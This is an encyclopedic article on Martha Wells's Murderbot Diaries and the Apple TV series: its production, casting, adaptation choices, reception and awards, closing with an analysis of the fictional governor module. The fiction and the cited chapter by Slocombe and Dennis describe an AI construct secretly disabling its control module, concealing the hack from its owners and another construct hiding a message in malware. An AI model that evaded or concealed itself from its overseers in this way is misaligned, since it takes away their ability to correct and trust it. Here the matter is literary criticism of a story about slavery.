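# Murderbot on Apple TV+: the security android that hacked its governor module

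## The books, the series and the world they are set in

*Murderbot* is an American science fiction comedy series about a security android that has secretly freed itself from the device that made it obey. The brothers Paul and Chris Weitz, who write and direct together, created it for the streaming service Apple TV+ (since renamed Apple TV), which released its ten episodes between May and July 2025. They adapted it from *All Systems Red*, a 2017 short novel by the American writer Martha Wells. Alexander Skarsgård plays the android, which privately calls itself Murderbot and which Wells always calls "it". Once free, it keeps doing its job, guarding a party of scientists on a distant planet, rather than attacking its owners or running away. It also watches as many soap operas as it can without anyone noticing.

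### Martha Wells and the Murderbot Diaries

Wells, a Texan born in 1964, had been publishing novels for more than twenty years before Murderbot, most of them fantasy. *Wells, Martha*, her entry in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, dates the first to 1993 and lists tie-in novels for *Stargate Atlantis* and *Star Wars*. In Slaughter's interview *Martha Wells Talks About Murderbot Diaries*, she said she had an idea for a science fiction short story and realized as she worked on it that it would be a novella of 30,000 words. That novella, *All Systems Red*, won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards, the main American prizes in the field.

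The sequels grew out of the first novella's ending. Wells told Byrd (2026), in *Martha Wells on Platform Decay, Found Families, and What’s Next for Murderbot*, that once she had decided Murderbot would leave the scientists, she wanted to write the story of how it got back to them. She told that story in three more novellas, all published in 2018. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot looks into its own past and meets Perihelion, a research ship's artificial intelligence, which it nicknames ART (for Asshole Research Transport). In *Rogue Protocol*, it looks for evidence against GrayCris, the corporation that tried to kill its scientists. *Exit Strategy* ends the arc. According to the synopsis in Civilian Reader's *Upcoming*, Murderbot heads home to help the scientists' leader, Dr. Mensah, submit evidence against GrayCris.

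The series continued with two novels, *Network Effect* (2020) and *System Collapse* (2023), and another novella, *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021). *Martha Wells' next 'Murderbot Diaries' book is 'the family roadtrip from hell'* gives May 5, 2026 as the release date of the eighth and newest book, *Platform Decay*. According to Subterranean Press' *Announcing PLATFORM DECAY by Martha Wells*, Murderbot volunteers for a rescue mission in the book and finds that it will have to spend a good deal of time with unfamiliar humans, including children.

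One more Murderbot book is due under Wells's current contract. *Tordotcom Publishing Acquires Six Martha Wells Books, Including Three Murderbot Diaries* (2021) announced the deal, and *System Collapse* and *Platform Decay* are two of the three. Wells told Byrd that the third will "certainly be the last one for a while", and that she would like to set it around Preservation, the scientists' home. She left open whether it would end the series.

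Wells's literary agency, Donald Maass, confirmed in *Deal* (2026) that she has also partnered with the publisher Cosmic Lighthouse for a graphic novel of *All Systems Red*, with a script by Erica Schultz and art by Gary Erskine. According to Bleeding Cool's *Erica Schultz & Gary Erskine Create Official Murderbot Graphic Novels*, it will contain a new Murderbot short story by Wells. The publisher planned to open a crowdfunding campaign on October 15, 2026, and to release retail editions in early 2028.

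### The Corporation Rim, constructs and bots

Murderbot works in the Corporation Rim, a region of space that companies rule. TV Obsessive's *Sue Chan Talks Building Dystopian World of Murderbot* (2026), an interview with the series' production designer, describes a future "where corporations rule everything". Many humans there work under indenture, a contract that binds them to an employer for years, and slavery for debt is accepted in this future, according to the SFE entry. The books are light in tone, as that entry also observes, but their background is often dark.

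The Preservation Alliance lies outside the Rim and governs itself, but its people have to deal with corporations when they want to travel or explore. In the novella, Preservation has paid for an option on the resources of an unclaimed planet and sends scientists to find out whether a larger share is worth bidding for. The scientists need insurance to make the trip, and the insurer won't cover them unless they also rent one of its security units. Murderbot calls the insurer only "the company". The company owns Murderbot, and the scientists are its clients.

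The stories distinguish several sorts of being that a newcomer could easily run together:

- A **bot** is wholly machine. Some bots haul cargo or fly ships, and their intelligence varies enormously. In the books ART, which is a bot in this sense, can outthink Murderbot.
- A **construct** is part machine and part human tissue, which the manufacturer grows by cloning. Constructs have never been human. In the Corporation Rim they are property.
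- An **augmented human** is a person, with a person's legal standing, who has had technology implanted. Gurathin, one of the Preservation scientists, can connect himself directly to computer systems in this way.

A SecUnit, short for security unit, is a construct that a company builds as an armed guard. It has guns in its arms and a human face, which it usually hides behind its armor's helmet. Without the armor it could pass for an augmented human, which matters at the end of the first season. The books also feature ComfortUnits, which are constructs that companies build for sex.

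Clients pay for a SecUnit to keep them alive. In the novella, Murderbot explains that it also records what they say and do, and that the company searches the recordings for anything it can sell. The scientists know they are being recorded, which gives them a practical reason to be wary of a SecUnit besides its heavy weapons.

Every construct contains a governor module, a device that enforces orders and punishes disobedience, if necessary by killing the construct. This makes constructs acceptable as rental products. People in the Corporation Rim say that a construct that escapes its module has "gone rogue", and they expect a rogue SecUnit to start murdering people. When the series begins, Murderbot is about to go rogue.

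### What happens in the first season

In the ten-episode series, the team that rents Murderbot has six members. Its leader, Ayda Mensah, is a terraforming specialist and the president of the Preservation Alliance. Gurathin is the technical expert, and Pin-Lee is a scientist and the team's lawyer. Ratthi studies wormholes, Bharadwaj is a geochemist, and Arada is a biologist.

Murderbot hacks its governor module and hides this. The company then rents it to the Preservation team, whose members accept it reluctantly. On the planet, a huge centipede-like animal attacks Bharadwaj and Arada. Murderbot saves them and shows Arada its face to calm her, and Gurathin grows suspicious. The team finds gaps in its maps. When DeltFall, the other survey team on the planet, stops answering calls, the Preservation team flies to its habitat. Murderbot finds everyone there dead. A hostile SecUnit fits Murderbot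 with a combat override module, which gives whoever supplied the module control of the SecUnit wearing it. Murderbot warns the team that it will kill them, then shoots itself.

The team repairs Murderbot. Gurathin discovers the hack, but Mensah decides to trust Murderbot. The team's emergency beacon explodes. Leebeebee, a supposed DeltFall survivor, shoots Gurathin in the knee and threatens the others, and Murderbot kills her. Gurathin then learns that Murderbot was involved in the deaths of 57 earlier clients, and tells the team. Murderbot leaves, then returns with a plan. It pretends to betray the team to GrayCris while Gurathin breaks into GrayCris's computers and launches its beacon. GrayCris is hunting illegally for alien remnants. The blast kills the GrayCris party and cripples Murderbot as it shields Mensah.

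Company technicians wipe Murderbot's memory and install a new governor module. Pin-Lee obtains an injunction to seize Murderbot as evidence, and Gurathin finds a copy of its memories and restores them. The team invites Murderbot to live free on their planet. That night Gurathin catches it sneaking away and lets it go, and it boards a transport ship.

Most of this plot comes from the novella. In Gizmodo's *Murderbot’s Creators on Finding the Right Tone for the Sci-Fi Comedy Thriller*, Weitz said that he and his brother had taken basically nothing out of the book and had added material to fill ten episodes. That is right about the plot, but two of the novella's scientists, Overse and Volescu, are missing from the series. The additions are larger than the cuts. Leebeebee and her killing are new to the series. The last episode is also mostly new, although Murderbot leaves in both versions. In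 the novella, it wakes after the explosion with its memory intact and its governor module still disabled, and learns that Mensah has bought its contract.

### How the series came to Apple

Producers had an option on the books from the late 2010s and at one point considered a film. The Weitz brothers joined later. Wells told *Locus* she thought she and the brothers had first exchanged emails in 2021, in an interview excerpted in Adelaide Fan Review's *Martha Wells* (2024).

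Accounts of the production often give 2022 as the year Apple ordered the series. That is a fair date for the decision to go ahead, but Apple (2023) did not announce the series until December 14, 2023, with ten episodes and Skarsgård in the lead. The earlier date comes from press reports of the same week. mxdwn, citing *Deadline*, reported that Apple had approved the project more than a year before. SpoilerTV's *Murderbot* (2023) called that earlier decision a "blinking green light", which sounds like approval on condition that the producers found their star.

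Strikes by Hollywood's writers and then its actors in 2023 took up most of the year in between. Engadget's *How Murderbot’s Chris and Paul Weitz adapted All Systems Red for TV* attributes the slow progress to the writers' strike and the pandemic. But *Apple TV+ to Adapt Martha Wells’ Murderbot; Alexander Skarsgård Set to Star* (2023) reports that the scripts for all ten episodes existed before the writers' strike, and SpoilerTV reported that the strikes had interrupted the casting of the title role. Casting therefore probably delayed the production more than writing did.

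The brothers wrote the series, ran it and directed some of the episodes. Skarsgård was an executive producer, as was David S. Goyer, who had made *Foundation* for Apple. Wells was a consulting producer and did more than that role sometimes involves on an adaptation. According to Engadget, the brothers sent her every version of the scripts for comment, and she also had a say in design and casting. She was therefore partly judging her own work when she approved of the series.

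Filming ran from March to June 2024 in Toronto and other parts of Ontario, mostly on location. The crew shot the scenes from *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon*, the soap opera Murderbot watches most, on a virtual production stage, where large screens behind the actors display the scenery. Paramount Television Studios was producing the series when Apple announced it, but CBS Studios had replaced it by summer 2025.

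The first two episodes appeared on May 16, 2025, and one more followed each Friday through July 11, as Apple (2025) had announced in April. Most episodes last under half an hour. Apple (2025) renewed the series for a second season on July 10, the day before the first season's finale.

### The second season

Apple published the new season's cast on August 19, 2026. In the same week, it released a short clip of Skarsgård's hands picking up a SecUnit helmet to announce that the season was in production, *AppleTV Sci-fi Hit Announces Production on Season 2* reported. The crew had moved from Ontario to Madrid and planned to shoot for 71 days.

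The whole Preservation team and the actors of *Sanctuary Moon* return for the second season. The newcomers include Michael Sheen, Wanda Sykes, Steve Buscemi, Tramell Tillman, Martha Plimpton and Patton Oswalt. Craig (2026) counted more than 20 newcomers in *Michael Sheen and Severance star join Murderbot season 2*, and Krajewski (2026) gave 26 in *Hitowy serial science fiction od Apple TV z terminem premiery drugiego sezonu*. Both figures look too high, because Apple's cast list, reproduced in The Futon Critic's *Your First Look at the Cast of "Murderbot" Season 2* (2026), has 27 names, including 11 people who were already in the first season.

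Krajewski reports, citing earlier remarks by Paul Weitz, that the scripts draw on the second, third and fourth books. These three novellas, all from 2018, run from Murderbot's search into its past to its return to Mensah. The first season needed extra material to stretch one novella over ten episodes, while the new season has to fit in three books, and the brothers have said that its episodes will be longer. Wells told Byrd that viewers will see more of *Sanctuary Moon* and some of Murderbot's other shows.

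It is not entirely clear whether filming has finished. In September 2026, Bleeding Cool described the season as "recently wrapping", but on November 7 Krajewski wrote that he thought work was still drawing to a close. He cited an interview in which Buscemi said that shooting had finished, but took this to mean only Buscemi's own scenes. In the same interview, Buscemi guessed that the season would come out in summer 2027. Apple had not announced a release date by then, so Buscemi's guess is the best indication available.

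## From first-person diary to television: casting, voice and tone

Murderbot narrates every page of *All Systems Red*, telling readers what it sees, what it thinks of the people around it and what it decides to keep from them. Much of the comedy comes from how little of this it says aloud, since its thoughts are those of an anxious, sarcastic employee but its speech sounds like a machine's. A camera can't record those thoughts. Engadget described the Weitz brothers' adaptation as an experiment in whether a hero can try to do nothing, and such a hero could easily be dull to watch if viewers can't hear what it is thinking.

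Wells's narrator also decides when readers learn things. The word "SecUnit" first appears on page 27, according to a Reactor book-club essay on the novella. By then Murderbot has told readers that it is a cyborg doing contract security work, has hacked its governor module and doesn't care much about the job. Television can't hold back facts this way, because viewers see the armor at once. The Weitzes start with the hack, which happens before the novella begins.

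### Voiceover, helmet and face

Paul Weitz and his brother kept the first person by turning it into a voiceover. Weitz told Molinsky (2025), in *Murderbot Is Ready for Its Close-Up (But Not Eye Contact)*, that people distrust narration because studios so often add it to failing blockbusters to explain the plot. The brothers had used two narrators in their film *About a Boy*, and hearing a character think seemed natural to them, as long as the thoughts play against what is on the screen. Without the voiceover, he said, the series would have "too much Robocop", since its hero would be a silent armored figure. The brothers later taught the method in a masterclass, Film Independent's *Bifurcating Character with Incisive and Witty Inner Monologue* (2025).

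Murderbot's helmet is opaque, so its clients can't see its expression. It also lets Murderbot watch its shows in private, on what TV Guide describes as a screen inside the helmet. But the helmet hides the star's face too, and Murderbot is often given a reason to open it. Skarsgård told WBUR (2025) that people don't normally ask a SecUnit to show its face, so Murderbot is very uncomfortable without the helmet, yet it can't say no when Mensah keeps asking. Murderbot is free to refuse, but refusing would reveal that it has hacked its governor module. Hogg (2025), in *Following the Data Stream of a Sentient Android for Murderbot*, reports that the visual effects crew digitally opened or closed the helmet in many shots after filming so that the edit would make sense.

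Once the helmet is open, Skarsgård has to do the hiding with his face. He told Salon (2025) that the part was all about avoiding eye contact, and that he played Murderbot in each scene as wanting to end the conversation and leave. Murderbot thinks people should only give and receive orders. Skarsgård told TV Week he found the stillness "a little scary" because it is hard to trust that doing nothing will be enough for an audience. Sometimes he ran the voiceover in his head during a take and reacted to it. At other times someone behind the camera read it aloud, which also helped the other actors. In Motion Picture Association's *“Murderbot” Star Alexander Skarsgård Reveals How He Brought the Awkward Android to Life*, he said he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time shaping the voiceover before and during the shoot. That early work matters for timing because a silent reaction has to last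 about as long as the thought that will play over it.

A scene in the second episode shows how these elements work together. Gurathin suspects that something is wrong with the SecUnit and has persuaded Mensah to leave it behind while she flies to an unmapped area in the hopper, the team's small aircraft. With Murderbot now in front of him, he wants it to look him in the eye.

Murderbot's first line, "Oh, great. Eye contact," is a thought. It explains that it hates eye contact, so it is watching Gurathin through the security cameras instead, which it considers much less creepy. The joke is at Murderbot's expense, since most people would find the cameras creepier, but viewers also learn where its attention is while Skarsgård's face shows nothing.

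Gurathin asks Murderbot to sit. Murderbot is uncomfortable with the idea because, it reflects, humans never ask a SecUnit to sit with them. Aloud, it says only that it is fine standing and thanks him. Even this is slightly risky, because equipment shouldn't have preferences. Gurathin answers, "I insist." A SecUnit with a working governor module couldn't keep declining as a person could, so the invitation has become an order and perhaps a test.

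The talk then turns to Mensah and Bharadwaj, who are out in the hopper. Gurathin says he is in contact with them and they are taking all necessary precautions. "I'm a necessary precaution, moron," Murderbot thinks. The line is the rudest in the exchange, but it is also a fair professional complaint, because Gurathin has talked Mensah out of taking her bodyguard, and in the same episode one of the planet's giant animals bears down on her. A viewer who heard only the dialogue would take this for a stiff, polite conversation between a suspicious man and an obedient machine.

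In other scenes, the voiceover expresses fear rather than contempt. When Ratthi tells Murderbot that it really seems to have human feelings, it swears in the voiceover, because seeming to have feelings could get it destroyed. Brett (2026), in *Review of Murderbot*, credits Skarsgård's dry narration and tiny eye and facial movements with showing both Murderbot's emotions and its efforts to hide them. Brett discloses that he is a friend of Wells and the archivist of her papers, so his praise deserves somewhat less weight, but critics with no such tie say much the same about the performance.

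### A male star as a being without gender

Wells gives Murderbot no gender, and the books leave its looks largely to the reader. For the series, the Weitzes chose Skarsgård, a tall, blond Swede who had played a seductive vampire in *True Blood*. Paul Weitz told Molinsky that they had gone by the actor's characteristics, not gender, and that women could have played the part. He listed Skarsgård's physical presence, a quirky sense of humor that contrasts with his looks, and a stubborn insistence on believing that the story's events could happen. Chris Weitz, in Nerdtropolis' *Inside Murderbot*, called him formidable in person but also a goofball who seems to have a strange inner monologue of his own. Skarsgård said in Winter Is Coming's *Alexander Skarsgård tells us about becoming Murderbot* that he wanted a "palate cleanser" after two dark films, *The Northman* and *Infinity Pool*.

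Money probably influenced the casting too. Apple's early approval seems to have depended on finding a star, and Molinsky reports that some people who would have preferred a non-binary actor accepted that the series needed a famous name to get made.

The objection predates the release. Den of Geek's *Will the Apple TV+ Adaptation Get The Murderbot Diaries Right?* predicted that Skarsgård would do the job very well, but complained of "a white dude" in a role that doesn't require one. It said that casting him would make Murderbot look like the default hero of a video game, and lamented the loss of an openness that the publishers had preserved. The book covers hide Murderbot's face behind a black visor, and Kevin R. Free reads the audiobooks in a voice that comes across as gender-neutral.

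Wells had no issue with the casting, but she did object to people who say Skarsgård is too pretty to be non-binary. She told Molinsky that saying this is bigoted, because non-binary people can look any way, including masculine. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks his looks rule him out, but it doesn't address Den of Geek's objection that the show gives a very familiar face to a character readers could picture however they liked.

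Baker-Whitelaw, in *Murderbot Review*, comes closer to an answer. She grants that the casting can look frustratingly conservative, but argues that the performance makes the face part of the story. Somebody else chose Murderbot's appearance, guided by their own biases about how a bodyguard should look, and Murderbot would rather hide it behind a helmet. This reading depends on viewers noticing how badly the character fits its body, which Skarsgård's performance makes easy to see.

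The costume and effects departments also helped address the question of Murderbot's gender. For years readers had emailed Wells to ask what it *really* was, as though she were hiding the answer. She wanted the series to settle this by showing Murderbot's whole body without armor, and the first two episodes do. Murderbot has no genitals, nipples, navel or body hair, and a later scene shows round joints like a doll's at its hips. Wells told Molinsky how glad she was that the Weitzes had agreed to this.

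The scripts are less careful in places. In the fifth episode, Leebeebee, the supposed DeltFall survivor, makes sexual comments about Murderbot, and no one on the team tells her to stop. Reactor's review of the episode found this out of keeping with the books and with the characters as the series draws them. Mensah, for example, corrects herself when she calls one of her children "he" instead of "they", and people with habits like that would surely have objected to the comments.

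### The autism reading and what readers taught Wells

Many readers call Murderbot autistic-coded, meaning that they recognize its traits as autistic although the story never uses the word. According to Den of Geek, Murderbot dislikes touch and eye contact, repeatedly rewatches its favorite shows, and uses them as models for conversations it finds difficult. A robot with these traits could easily have become an insulting stereotype of autistic people as "robotic" and without feelings. Murderbot avoids this because it has so many feelings. The same article describes it as grumpy, sad, scared and lonely, and as having trouble processing these feelings because it also hates being around people.

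Other readers have seen themselves in Murderbot for other reasons. MPR News' *Sulky, cynical 'Murderbot' is one of sci-fi's most human characters* (2019) describes possible parallels with coming out, with the lives of trans people and immigrants, and with the experience of anyone who feels a need to hide an essential part of themselves.

Wells didn't plan any of the autistic traits. She told Molinsky that she wrote Murderbot the way she normally writes her characters, but that writing in the first person led her to put much more of herself into it. She already knew she had problems with anxiety. Then readers began asking how she had portrayed neurodiversity (natural differences in how people's brains work, including autism) so well. In Scientific American's *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, she recalled her reaction: "That's just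 how my brain works." She had assumed everybody thought like this.

The more of these discussions she read, the more they explained, and she now says that she is probably on the autism spectrum, though she presents this as her own conclusion and mentions no diagnosis. She told Molinsky that when she was a child in the 1970s, children, especially girls, didn't get diagnoses for things like ADHD, and adults thought of them as bad kids. Many readers have told her that the books helped them work out similar things about themselves.

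She told Scientific American that readers identify more easily with a specific character than with a generic one, contrary to what genre writers often suppose. She had been very specific about what Murderbot feels, and people with quite different lives recognized themselves in it.

The scene with Gurathin bothers some viewers because they read Murderbot as autistic. Baker-Whitelaw objects that the series has humans force Murderbot to look them in the eye instead of accommodating a famously autistic-coded character. The scene doesn't side with Gurathin, since the voiceover keeps the audience on Murderbot's side throughout. But she is right that something has changed. In the novella, Gurathin also presses Murderbot about why it doesn't want to look at people, but more than one of his colleagues defends it. Ratthi tells him to stop being mean to it.

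The series does have a scene about accommodation, but it criticizes unwanted friendliness. Ratthi badly wants to be Murderbot's friend and keeps trying to talk to it about its feelings. The others see that he is making it miserable. Paul Weitz told Molinsky that these attempts to bond are cruel, and that the scene seemed real to him because people can care about each other and still drive each other crazy.

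### What the Weitzes changed

The brothers kept the novella's structure. Skarsgård told Inverse that it was so clean and had so much momentum that nobody saw a reason to alter it. The changes lie mostly in what surrounds it:

| | *All Systems Red* | First season |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 160 pages | Ten episodes of 22 to 34 minutes |
| Point of view | Murderbot's throughout | Murderbot's voiceover, plus scenes it doesn't witness |
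| Mensah | A steady leader | A steady leader who has panic attacks |
| Gurathin | An augmented human who distrusts Murderbot | The same, with a past as a corporate spy |
| The rest of the team | Lightly sketched | A married couple, a third partner and their quarrels |
| How companies make SecUnits | A few bitter remarks | Scenes of bored workers assembling them badly |

In an interview with Reactor, Chris Weitz compared the enlarged story to fan fiction with amazing resources. Wells had a say in the few cuts. She told Molinsky that when the brothers proposed cutting one character, she might ask whether they could cut a different one instead.

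The change in point of view led to most of the other changes. The series sometimes leaves Murderbot's perspective, although Film Independent describes it as told entirely through Murderbot's lens. Viewers follow Mensah to the unmapped area while Murderbot is stuck in the habitat, and a flashback in the seventh episode shows that Gurathin was suicidal and spying for the Corporation Rim when he met Mensah. The flashback gives him a reason to mistrust a corporate machine and to be fiercely protective of her. In the novella, readers know only what Murderbot has bothered to find out about him.

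Mensah's panic attacks do something similar for her. They also fit the books. The brothers told Molinsky they found it fascinating that Wells's characters suffer psychologically from the violence they go through, while the heroes of much science fiction blast a hundred enemies and go on joking. In the sixth episode, after an explosion strands her with Murderbot, Mensah becomes convinced she is dying. Murderbot checks her vital signs and tells her she isn't having a heart attack. This doesn't help, so it shows her an episode of *Sanctuary Moon* in which a character teaches a breathing exercise, and Mensah breathes along until her heart rate settles.

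The relationships within the team are mainly there for comedy. Arada and Pin-Lee are married, Arada is attracted to Ratthi, and Ratthi is more interested in Pin-Lee. Murderbot monitors their pulse rates, concludes that they are thinking about sex and calls this "horrible."

In a review for the online speculative fiction magazine Strange Horizons, Amritesh shows what these additions do to the scene in which Murderbot, fitted with the combat override module, asks the team to kill it. In the novella, the prose breaks up as Murderbot's systems fail: time glitches, thoughts scatter, and the reader is as alone as Murderbot is. In the series, the scientists all refuse, and when Murderbot shoots itself anyway, they see it and grieve. Amritesh concludes that the book makes readers feel like Murderbot, while the series shows viewers what it is like to be around it. He likes both, though he finds that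 the extra length turns the novella's sprint into "a wandering marathon".

### Did the series flatten the books?

Reviewers who know the books have complained about the series' tone and politics. In *The Reason Murderbot's Tone Feels Off*, Angela Watercutter wrote in *Wired* that the tone differs significantly from that of the books, and pointed to changes in Murderbot, Mensah and Wells's social commentary. Baker-Whitelaw similarly thinks the series softens Wells's world into a more mainstream, goofy kind of genre comedy and makes the Preservation team immature and foolish. She singles out slightly condescending jokes about polyamory and deciding everything as a group. In the books, she notes, the same people are serious scientists who represent a kinder way of life.

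The brothers told Molinsky that they wanted a comedy of manners inside a working science fiction plot with real stakes, and that it risked sliding into parody. They rejected takes that made them laugh if they couldn't believe in the character. They also tried not to make the scientists the butt of the joke except where the story needed it, since the scientists are capable and regret losing their research even while trying to stay alive. The characters talk like people today, on the theory that their far-future speech has been auto-translated for the audience, which explains the word "hippies".

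Critics disagreed about how far they succeeded. Gizmodo's *Murderbot Is a Funny, Violent Exploration* found the mockery of the team gentle and never mean-spirited, and KQED thought the series narrowly balanced very dark comedy with straight science fiction action. Autostraddle thought the balance was unsteady, leaving the series neither funny enough for a comedy nor deep enough for a drama. Its reviewer contrasts Noma Dumezweni (Mensah) and Tamara Podemski (Bharadwaj), who act in earnest, with Anna Konkle, who plays Leebeebee as if she were in a *Saturday Night Live* sketch. The complaint about tone has some merit, at least for the middle episodes in which Konkle appears.

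The complaint about politics is weaker, or at least needs narrowing. Strange Horizons argues, citing several scenes, that the series has more anti-corporate material than the novella. Technicians grumble about constant glitches while assembling heavily armed SecUnits, and Murderbot says in voiceover that it is a relief to know its makers had rigorous quality control. Other characters describe indentures that never end, hazardous shifts at one and a half times the normal rate, and workers who spend their earnings on a license to have a child. The Preservation team is horrified, but the people of the Corporation Rim find all of this normal and justify the license by saying that children use up resources.

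The series also deals openly with slavery, which Wells says was her subject from the start. In the first episode, a member of Mensah's team tells the company that they aren't comfortable with a sentient construct being made to work for them, and the company answers that their beliefs make no difference.

The Weitzes therefore kept Wells's criticism of corporations and, if anything, made it more explicit, though a reader who liked the novella's quick asides might reasonably miss them. The show does weaken her alternative to corporate rule. Wells told Molinsky that she created the Preservation Alliance to show that a good society is possible if people work toward it. Viewers who mostly laugh at its representatives are less likely to take that possibility seriously, and Baker-Whitelaw's objection holds to that extent.

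### Scores and awards

Most critics were still favorable. Rotten Tomatoes, which counts the share of positive reviews, gives the first season 96 percent from 76 critics, with an average score of 7.5 out of 10. The 96 percent is the critics' figure, although Scientific American called it an audience rating. Metacritic, which calculates a weighted average of scores, gives the season 70 out of 100 from 28 critics. Judging by these scores, nearly all of them seem to have liked the series, most of them moderately. Baker-Whitelaw was typical. She gave it 6.5 despite her objections and said she would happily watch a second season.

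Voters for science fiction's own awards were keener on the series. In June 2026 it won the Ray Bradbury Nebula Award for Outstanding Dramatic Presentation, according to Gizmodo's *The Winners of the 61st Nebula Awards Are Here*. On August 30 the ninth episode, "All Systems Red", won the Hugo for Best Dramatic Presentation, Short Form, according to LAcon V (2026), the convention that administered this year's Hugos. It beat episodes of *Severance* and *Pluribus*, as well as *Murderbot*'s own finale. The first episode also received enough nominations to be a finalist, but The Hugo Awards' *2026 Hugo Awards* (2026) records that the showrunners withdrew it because the rules limit how many episodes of one series can compete. The novella had won a Nebula and a Hugo years earlier, so many of these voters probably knew the book, and the adaptation's changes evidently didn't put them off.

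## The governor module: how it controls a SecUnit and how it is disabled

When Murderbot politely tells Gurathin that it is fine standing, it is imitating a SecUnit whose governor module still works. This takes constant care because a working module controls so much of what a SecUnit does. Wells said in Embedded's *Robot Bechdel Test* that SecUnits suffer terrible punishment if they deviate from any order. In "Compulsory", a short story set between the hack and *All Systems Red*, Murderbot says the module used to control 93 percent of its behavior.

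### What the module forbids and how it punishes

The books describe the module only in passing. In *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, a chapter that combines literary criticism with computer science, Slocombe and Dennis (2021) found the descriptions somewhat vague. Still, the passages they collect are enough to reconstruct most of how the module works.

In the novella, Murderbot recalls that the module made it stay within 100 meters of at least one client, "or it would fry me". Murderbot also has to speak respectfully to clients, even when they are about to accidentally kill themselves. HubSystem, the central computer on a job, could log any rudeness and have the module punish it. *Exit Strategy* adds that SecUnits with working modules can't hack other systems unless a human directs them to. Recaps of the series focus on simpler rules. According to Ready Steady Cut, the module makes SecUnits do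 whatever humans say and keeps them from murdering their employers.

*Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) quotes Murderbot's comparison of the punishment to "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out". Combined with the 100-meter rule, this means nobody has to watch a SecUnit or call it back, because the module will hurt or kill it for walking away. When Wells explained constructs to Rivera (2020) in *Surviving the Corporate Galaxy*, she mentioned the distance limit and the module's power to kill together, and added "So it's slavery".

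In *Network Effect*, Murderbot says that dead clients don't count toward the 100-meter limit, since otherwise a SecUnit could kill one and carry the body around. It then admits that this wouldn't really work, because even the module could have figured that out. Slocombe and Dennis conclude that a module has limited awareness of context and is more than a list of banned actions with a penalty attached.

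The governor module's rules work in different ways. A SecUnit can apparently be rude to a client and then suffer for it, so that rule is a deterrent, but the module seems to make killing an owner impossible. The passages that Slocombe and Dennis cite don't show where the line between the two kinds of rule falls. The difference matters because a desperate SecUnit might decide to endure pain in order to break a rule, which wouldn't get it past a real block.

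### Why constructs have modules and bots don't

Companies don't put governor modules in bots, even though a bot like ART is far more intelligent than any SecUnit. Slocombe and Dennis explain that a bot's programming already controls it, and that the books never show a bot violating its programming. A construct's head also contains human neural tissue, which isn't programmed. In the novella, Murderbot blames one of its impulses on its organic parts and says the governor is supposed to suppress such impulses. Murderbot explains in *Artificial Condition* that memory purges are always partial because they can't reach the organic parts.

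This explanation fits most of what the books show, but it fits ART less well. Slocombe and Dennis point out that ART's programming is broad enough to allow the ship something like an inner life. If programming allows a bot that much freedom, it is hard to see why owners trust programming so completely. They suggest that the module may serve less to keep a machine safe than to make a partly human being more pliable, which fits Wells's remark about slavery.

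### Two versions of the hack

The first episode shows the hack. Murderbot has spent six months guarding a team of miners at a remote station, and Moviedelic's *Murderbot Episode 1 and 2 Recap* says it has been working on its module throughout. On the last night, the miners get drunk and torment it. The Geekiary's *Murderbot 1×01 & 1×02 Review* describes one of them burning it for laughs. Murderbot then finds the code, and an on-screen alert shows that the module is disabled.

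Murderbot keeps taking orders to avoid being destroyed. According to Doux Reviews' *Murderbot FreeCommerce* (2025), the company would dissolve a rogue unit's human components in acid and break down its metal ones for parts. Murderbot meets the Preservation team soon after gaining its freedom.

Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017) opens "well over 35,000 hours" after the hack, so Murderbot has been hiding it for about four years. The novella also gives a different reason for the hack than the series does. After Murderbot lost control of its systems and killed clients, the company retrieved it and installed a new governor module. Murderbot says it hacked the new one "so that it wouldn't happen again". It worked out the codes from a download that happened to include the specifications for all the company's systems.

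In the novella, the deaths came before the hack, when the company still had a module inside Murderbot, but some press accounts reverse this order. Liptak, in *Martha Wells on writing an anxious, relatable killbot*, writes that Murderbot killed a number of people shortly after it hacked its governor. KBIA (2021) gets the timing right, reporting that the hack happened over 35,000 hours ago and that Murderbot has preferred entertainment to a killing spree ever since. The order matters because if the deaths had followed the hack, Murderbot would be a fair example of what people in the Corporation Rim fear from a rogue.

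### Where the module sits

Slocombe and Dennis use the books to ask how anyone would design a governor module. It could hold a model of everything it permits and make any other action impossible, but the designer would then have to account for every state the mind might get into. Or it could hold a set of prohibitions and allow everything else. They compare the second design to the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in 1942. Asimov's robots may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and protect themselves unless that would break either of the first two. Within those limits they act independently.

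SecUnits and ComfortUnits seem to have the kind of governor module that prohibits certain acts, rather than one that requires permission for each act. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot learns of four ComfortUnits that had no orders and chose to help people in danger, which they could hardly have done if they had needed permission for everything. But the module also prohibits disobedience, so a construct that has a fair amount of freedom loses almost all of it when someone gives it an order. If the order is to sit, sitting is the only action allowed.

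The designer also has to decide where the module goes. It can come before the mind's decision-making, so that the mind considers only permissible actions. This takes a lot of processing, because the module has to evaluate everything before the mind can weigh any other consideration. The module also becomes part of how the mind works, so removing it would leave a mind that couldn't think at all. Alternatively, the module can sit beside decision-making and approve or reject whatever the mind proposes. Slocombe and Dennis compare this to a conscience, or to Jiminy Cricket. This design takes less processing, but someone can remove the module and leave a working mind behind.

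Finally, they ask at what stage the module steps in. In their terms, an AI *conceives* of an action when the action is a possible solution to a problem, *desires* it when it is the preferred solution, and *performs* it when it carries it out. A module that prevents murder could act at any of these stages. The AI might never think of killing, might think of it without wanting to do it, or might want to do it but be unable to.

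Their best evidence comes from a ComfortUnit in *Artificial Condition* that has a working governor module and belongs to a woman named Tlacey. It proposes to Murderbot that they kill all the humans. Murderbot suspects that the line came from Tlacey, but it senses real intensity behind the words and asks whether Tlacey knows that the ComfortUnit wants to kill her. The ComfortUnit answers that she does. It can evidently conceive of killing its owner and want to do it, and Tlacey tolerates this because she trusts the module to stop the ComfortUnit from acting on that desire.

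The governor module stops direct violence, but it doesn't stop the ComfortUnit from asking Murderbot for help, even though helping might well involve killing Tlacey. The ComfortUnit hides the message "Please help me" in a package of malware that it sends to Murderbot.

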